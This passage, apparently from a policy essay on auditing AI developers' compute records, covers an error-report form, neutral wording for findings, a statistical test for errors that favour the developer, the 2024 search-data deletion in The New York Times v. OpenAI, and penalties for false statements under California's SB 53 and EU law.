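*How much fraud and error does government face today?* (Reddaway, 2024) gives the National Audit Office's rough estimate of combined fraud and error across the British government, which was £55 billion to £81 billion for 2023–24. The Treasury now requires departments to publish an estimate for any activity that is significant to the department as a whole and likely to involve significant fraud and error, according to Civil Service World's *Why new Treasury rules on estimating fraud and error could help drive savings*. A regulator could use the same two tests to decide which categories of compute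 need their own error rate.

### A reporting form for AI records

No assurance standard prescribes an error report for compute ledgers. The suggested form below borrows from these public bodies. It uses the earlier sample of 150 hours, six of which were in mislabeled jobs, and adds some invented details.

| Line | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Meaning of "error" | A recorded purpose that differs from the published criteria, for any reason |
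| Unit and denominator | H100-hours, out of 91 million logged from 1 July to 30 September 2026; idle and unexplained hours left out |
| Known error | 400,000 hours, in six jobs |
| Projected error | 3.64 million hours, or 4% |
| Interval | 95% upper limit of 7.9% |
| Direction | Five errors lowered the reported research total and one raised it |
| Cause | Wrong labels from one script, four; unclear rule, one; wrong label entered by hand, one; missing logs, none |
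| Correction | The developer relabeled every job the script had touched, which leaves a projected error of 1.3% and an upper limit of 4.2% |
| Developer's response | Accepts five findings; disputes the one that depends on the unclear rule |
| Suspected fraud | "This report does not assess intent. We send any suspicion of fraud to the regulator in confidence." |

The cause of an error matters because it determines the remedy. A developer can prevent missing logs by keeping a second copy, but whoever wrote the criteria has to reword an unclear rule. Wrong labels may require the developer to repair software or train staff.

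The auditor should state how they know the cause of an error. They can read a script and confirm that it gave four jobs the wrong label. If an engineer says she clicked the wrong item, the report should attribute that explanation to the developer unless other evidence supports it. Without that attribution, the auditor would be vouching for an innocent motive they had not tested.

The developer's response should appear beside the finding, so that readers don't have to look for it in a press release. It should be short and specific. An auditor can check a claim like "We dispute job 0921-0044 because its output was never used for training", but not a general assurance like "we take accuracy seriously".

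The sentence on fraud should be the same in every report. If an auditor wrote "we made no referrals" in most quarters and left it out in one, readers would guess that the auditor had made a referral. The European Court of Auditors can publish a count of 17 cases because they could involve any of a huge number of recipients in 27 countries, but in a report on one AI developer, even a count of one would be an accusation against that company.

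An auditor can't soften an opinion for the sake of confidentiality. If the auditor suspects that one team faked its labels and can't find independent evidence to support those labels, the opinion has to change. The auditor can explain that they couldn't rely on the team's labels and give the number of hours affected, without accusing anyone of faking labels.

### Rewriting an accusation

Suppose that a draft report on the same ledger contains this sentence:

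> The company hid 3.6 million hours of AI research by passing them off as customer service.

"Hid" and "passing them off" both allege intent. The sentence also treats a projection as though the auditor had found all 3.6 million hours, and assumes that every error went in the same direction. A neutral version might read:

> Six of the 150 logged hours we sampled were in jobs with the wrong recorded purpose. We project that 4% of the 91 million logged hours, or 3.64 million, have this error, and we are 95% confident that the true rate is below 7.9%. Five of the six errors lowered the reported research total. We did not assess why people chose these labels.

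The second version is longer but more useful to someone who suspects the company, because it gives the direction of the errors and figures they can check. "We noted some minor clerical discrepancies" would have been as biased as the original, but in the company's favour. "Clerical" implies that nobody meant any harm, which the auditor didn't test either, and "minor" is hard to defend when the upper limit exceeds the 5% materiality limit.

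### The lost search data in The New York Times v. OpenAI

A dispute in 2024 shows that even opponents in a lawsuit can describe a loss of evidence without alleging bad faith. The New York Times and the Daily News were suing OpenAI for using their articles to train its models. OpenAI had given the newspapers' lawyers and experts two virtual machines to search its training data for the articles, and they had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November.

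According to the lawyers' letter to the court, OpenAI engineers erased the search data stored on one of the machines on 14 November. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original folder structure and file names. The lawyers wrote that the recovered files therefore couldn't be used to determine where the articles had been used in OpenAI's models, and that their team had to redo a lot of work. They also wrote that they had no reason to believe the deletion was intentional.

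OpenAI gave a different account. It said the plaintiffs had asked for a change to one machine's settings, and that this change removed the folder structure and some file names from a drive meant for temporary storage. It also said there was no reason to think any files had been lost.

The deletion erased the newspapers' work on the training data, not the training data itself, so a headline about OpenAI deleting evidence could easily give the wrong impression. TechCrunch's headline called the deletion accidental, which went slightly further than the lawyers, who had said only that they had no reason to believe it was deliberate.

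An auditor could report an incident like this without deciding who was at fault. The auditor could give the date, what was lost and what was recovered, the hours of work affected, and each side's explanation, and could also recommend that reviewers keep a copy of their results on a machine the developer doesn't control.

### When most errors favour the developer

Honest mistakes should sometimes help the company that makes them and sometimes hurt it, so if nearly all of a company's errors help it, an auditor has reason to ask why.

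Suppose an auditor finds 15 independent errors in a ledger and 14 of them lower the reported research total, which favours a developer under a cap on research. If each error were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 14 in the developer's favour would be:

P = (15 + 1) / 2^15 = 16 / 32,768 = 1 / 2,048

Fifteen errors can each go for or against the developer, which gives 32,768 possible outcomes. Exactly one error goes against the developer in 15 of those outcomes, and none does in one. Chance alone would therefore produce a result this lopsided in about one in 2,000 ledgers with 15 errors.

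The calculation makes an even split unlikely as an explanation, but errors might split unevenly for several innocent reasons. The result therefore doesn't mean there is only a 1 in 2,000 chance that the developer is honest.

**Shared causes.** If one script mislabeled 12 of the 14 jobs, those 12 errors count as one cause, leaving three independent causes that favour the developer and one that doesn't. A split at least that favourable to the developer would occur by chance 5 times in 16. In the form above, five of the six errors favoured the developer, but four of them came from the same script, so the direction of the errors is weak evidence of anything.

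**Selective checking.** Staff may look harder for errors that hurt the developer. Suppose a ledger starts with 50 errors in each direction, and staff find and fix 90% of those that make research look too high but only 30% of those that make it look too low. That leaves 5 errors against the developer and 35 in its favour. If 15 errors were drawn at random from a population with that split, at least 14 would favour the developer about 42% of the time. Nobody knowingly entered a false label in this example, but the developer's checks were biased and it should fix them.

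The auditor also has to decide before the test which direction of error favours the developer. A developer under a cap on research benefits from a lower research total, but a company trying to impress investors might prefer a higher one. Choosing the direction after seeing the errors would double the probability to about 1 in 1,000. Testing many teams or categories also raises the risk of a false alarm, as do repeated audits.

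The size of the errors also matters. If the 14 favourable errors were 2,000 hours each and the unfavourable one was 100,000, the developer would have overstated its research by 72,000 hours overall. An auditor should therefore publish the total hours of error in each direction as well as the number of errors.

Most samples will contain too few errors for this test to be useful. If a sample contains three errors, all three would favour the developer by chance one time in eight. At an error rate of 4%, an auditor would need about 375 draws to expect 15 errors. Combining samples from several quarters would help, as long as the criteria stayed the same.

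A lopsided result that remains after these checks justifies an inquiry. The auditor could sample more jobs from the teams involved, look at who changed labels and when, and ask whether staff had instructions about borderline cases. Unlike the probability of the result arising by chance, an email telling engineers to keep research under 15% "however you have to label it" would be evidence of intent.

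### Can neutral wording hide misconduct?

A dishonest developer could benefit when auditors report errors without alleging misconduct. A company that mislabeled research every quarter might receive four error reports in a year and correct each error only after the auditor found it. An auditor who depended on the company's fees might also prefer to blame an unclear rule when the evidence pointed to misconduct.

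The form makes it easier to see when errors keep favouring the company, the same cause keeps recurring and the company corrects only what the auditor found. But this works only if the auditor reports these facts even when they look bad. Neutral wording should leave out only conclusions about intent that the evidence doesn't support.

Auditors also need a working channel for reporting suspected fraud. The European Court of Auditors' *Auditors flag weaknesses in EU’s anti-fraud fight* (2025) reports that EU anti-fraud bodies received 27,000 allegations between 2022 and 2024, and that poor exchange of information reduced the number of investigations and delayed some. The European Anti-Fraud Office conducts administrative investigations, and the European Public Prosecutor's Office conducts criminal ones. In an interview in The Brussels Times' *EU auditors criticize anti-fraud bodies for inefficient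 co-operation*, the auditors said that some cases would inevitably go to both offices because EU bodies have to report suspicions to each. A law on AI audits could avoid some of this duplication and delay by naming one recipient and giving it a deadline to tell the auditor whether it will investigate.

The auditor should have no more discretion over referrals than Murphy says his auditors have. If referral were optional, every referral would look like a personal accusation, and an auditor who wanted to keep a client could choose not to refer it. A regulator could check that the auditor follows the rule by reading a sample of the auditor's files each year.

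A small number of referrals wouldn't show that developers were honest, because an audit that isn't designed to detect fraud will probably miss much of it. The Brussels Times wrote that 19 suspected frauds could seem surprisingly low given the EU's error rate, and this limitation may explain the number. A sample that mostly catches wrong labels would probably miss much of the fraud too, particularly if the people who faked a label also prepared the evidence for it.

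### Penalties for false statements

The law can treat honest and dishonest misstatements differently even if both count equally toward an error rate. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

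A false compute figure might fall outside that rule if the company published it separately, which is a practical argument for Dean and Larsen's suggestion that developers put the VCAD in the safety framework. The EU's law is stricter. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request, so a company can be fined for carelessness even if it deceived no one.

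Imposing the same penalty for deception, carelessness and promptly corrected errors can discourage developers from reporting their mistakes. Suppose a developer discovers that its last ledger left out a large run, and thinks there is a 30% chance that an auditor will find the omission. If the fine is $1 million whether or not the developer reports the omission itself, reporting costs $1 million, while silence has an expected cost of $300,000. A fine of less than $300,000 for self-reported omissions would make reporting cheaper, so the law doesn't have to offer complete immunity.

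Neither amount matters much to the largest developers. Anthropic spent an average of about $2 million an hour on compute in the first half of 2026, so the maximum fine under SB 53 equals about half an hour of that spending. Such a company would probably care more about whether a regulator treated its next report as unverified.

Some evidence suggests that protecting companies from penalties encourages them to report their own errors. In a 2008 paper, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduced penalties for companies that disclosed their own violations. They found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement measures, and if they received immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The programme covered pollution rules, and AI developers may behave differently, but the finding suggests that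 leniency works best alongside inspections.

Protection could also encourage a developer to publish a favourable figure first and correct it only when an audit begins. US tax rules address a similar problem by generally letting taxpayers avoid the accuracy penalty if they correct an honest mistake before the IRS contacts them about an examination, but not if they filed a fraudulent return. For compute records, protection could end when the auditor asks about an entry or 30 days after staff discover the mistake, whichever comes first. Dated corrections and nightly hashes would help show when the developer acted.

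The protection should reduce the penalty but keep the correction public. The developer would publish the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change, and the auditor could apply the direction test to the corrections. If corrections were equally likely to go up or down, the chance that eight independent corrections in a row would all raise the reported research total is 1 in 256. Such a run would give the regulator good reason to ask why the developer's first figure was always too low.
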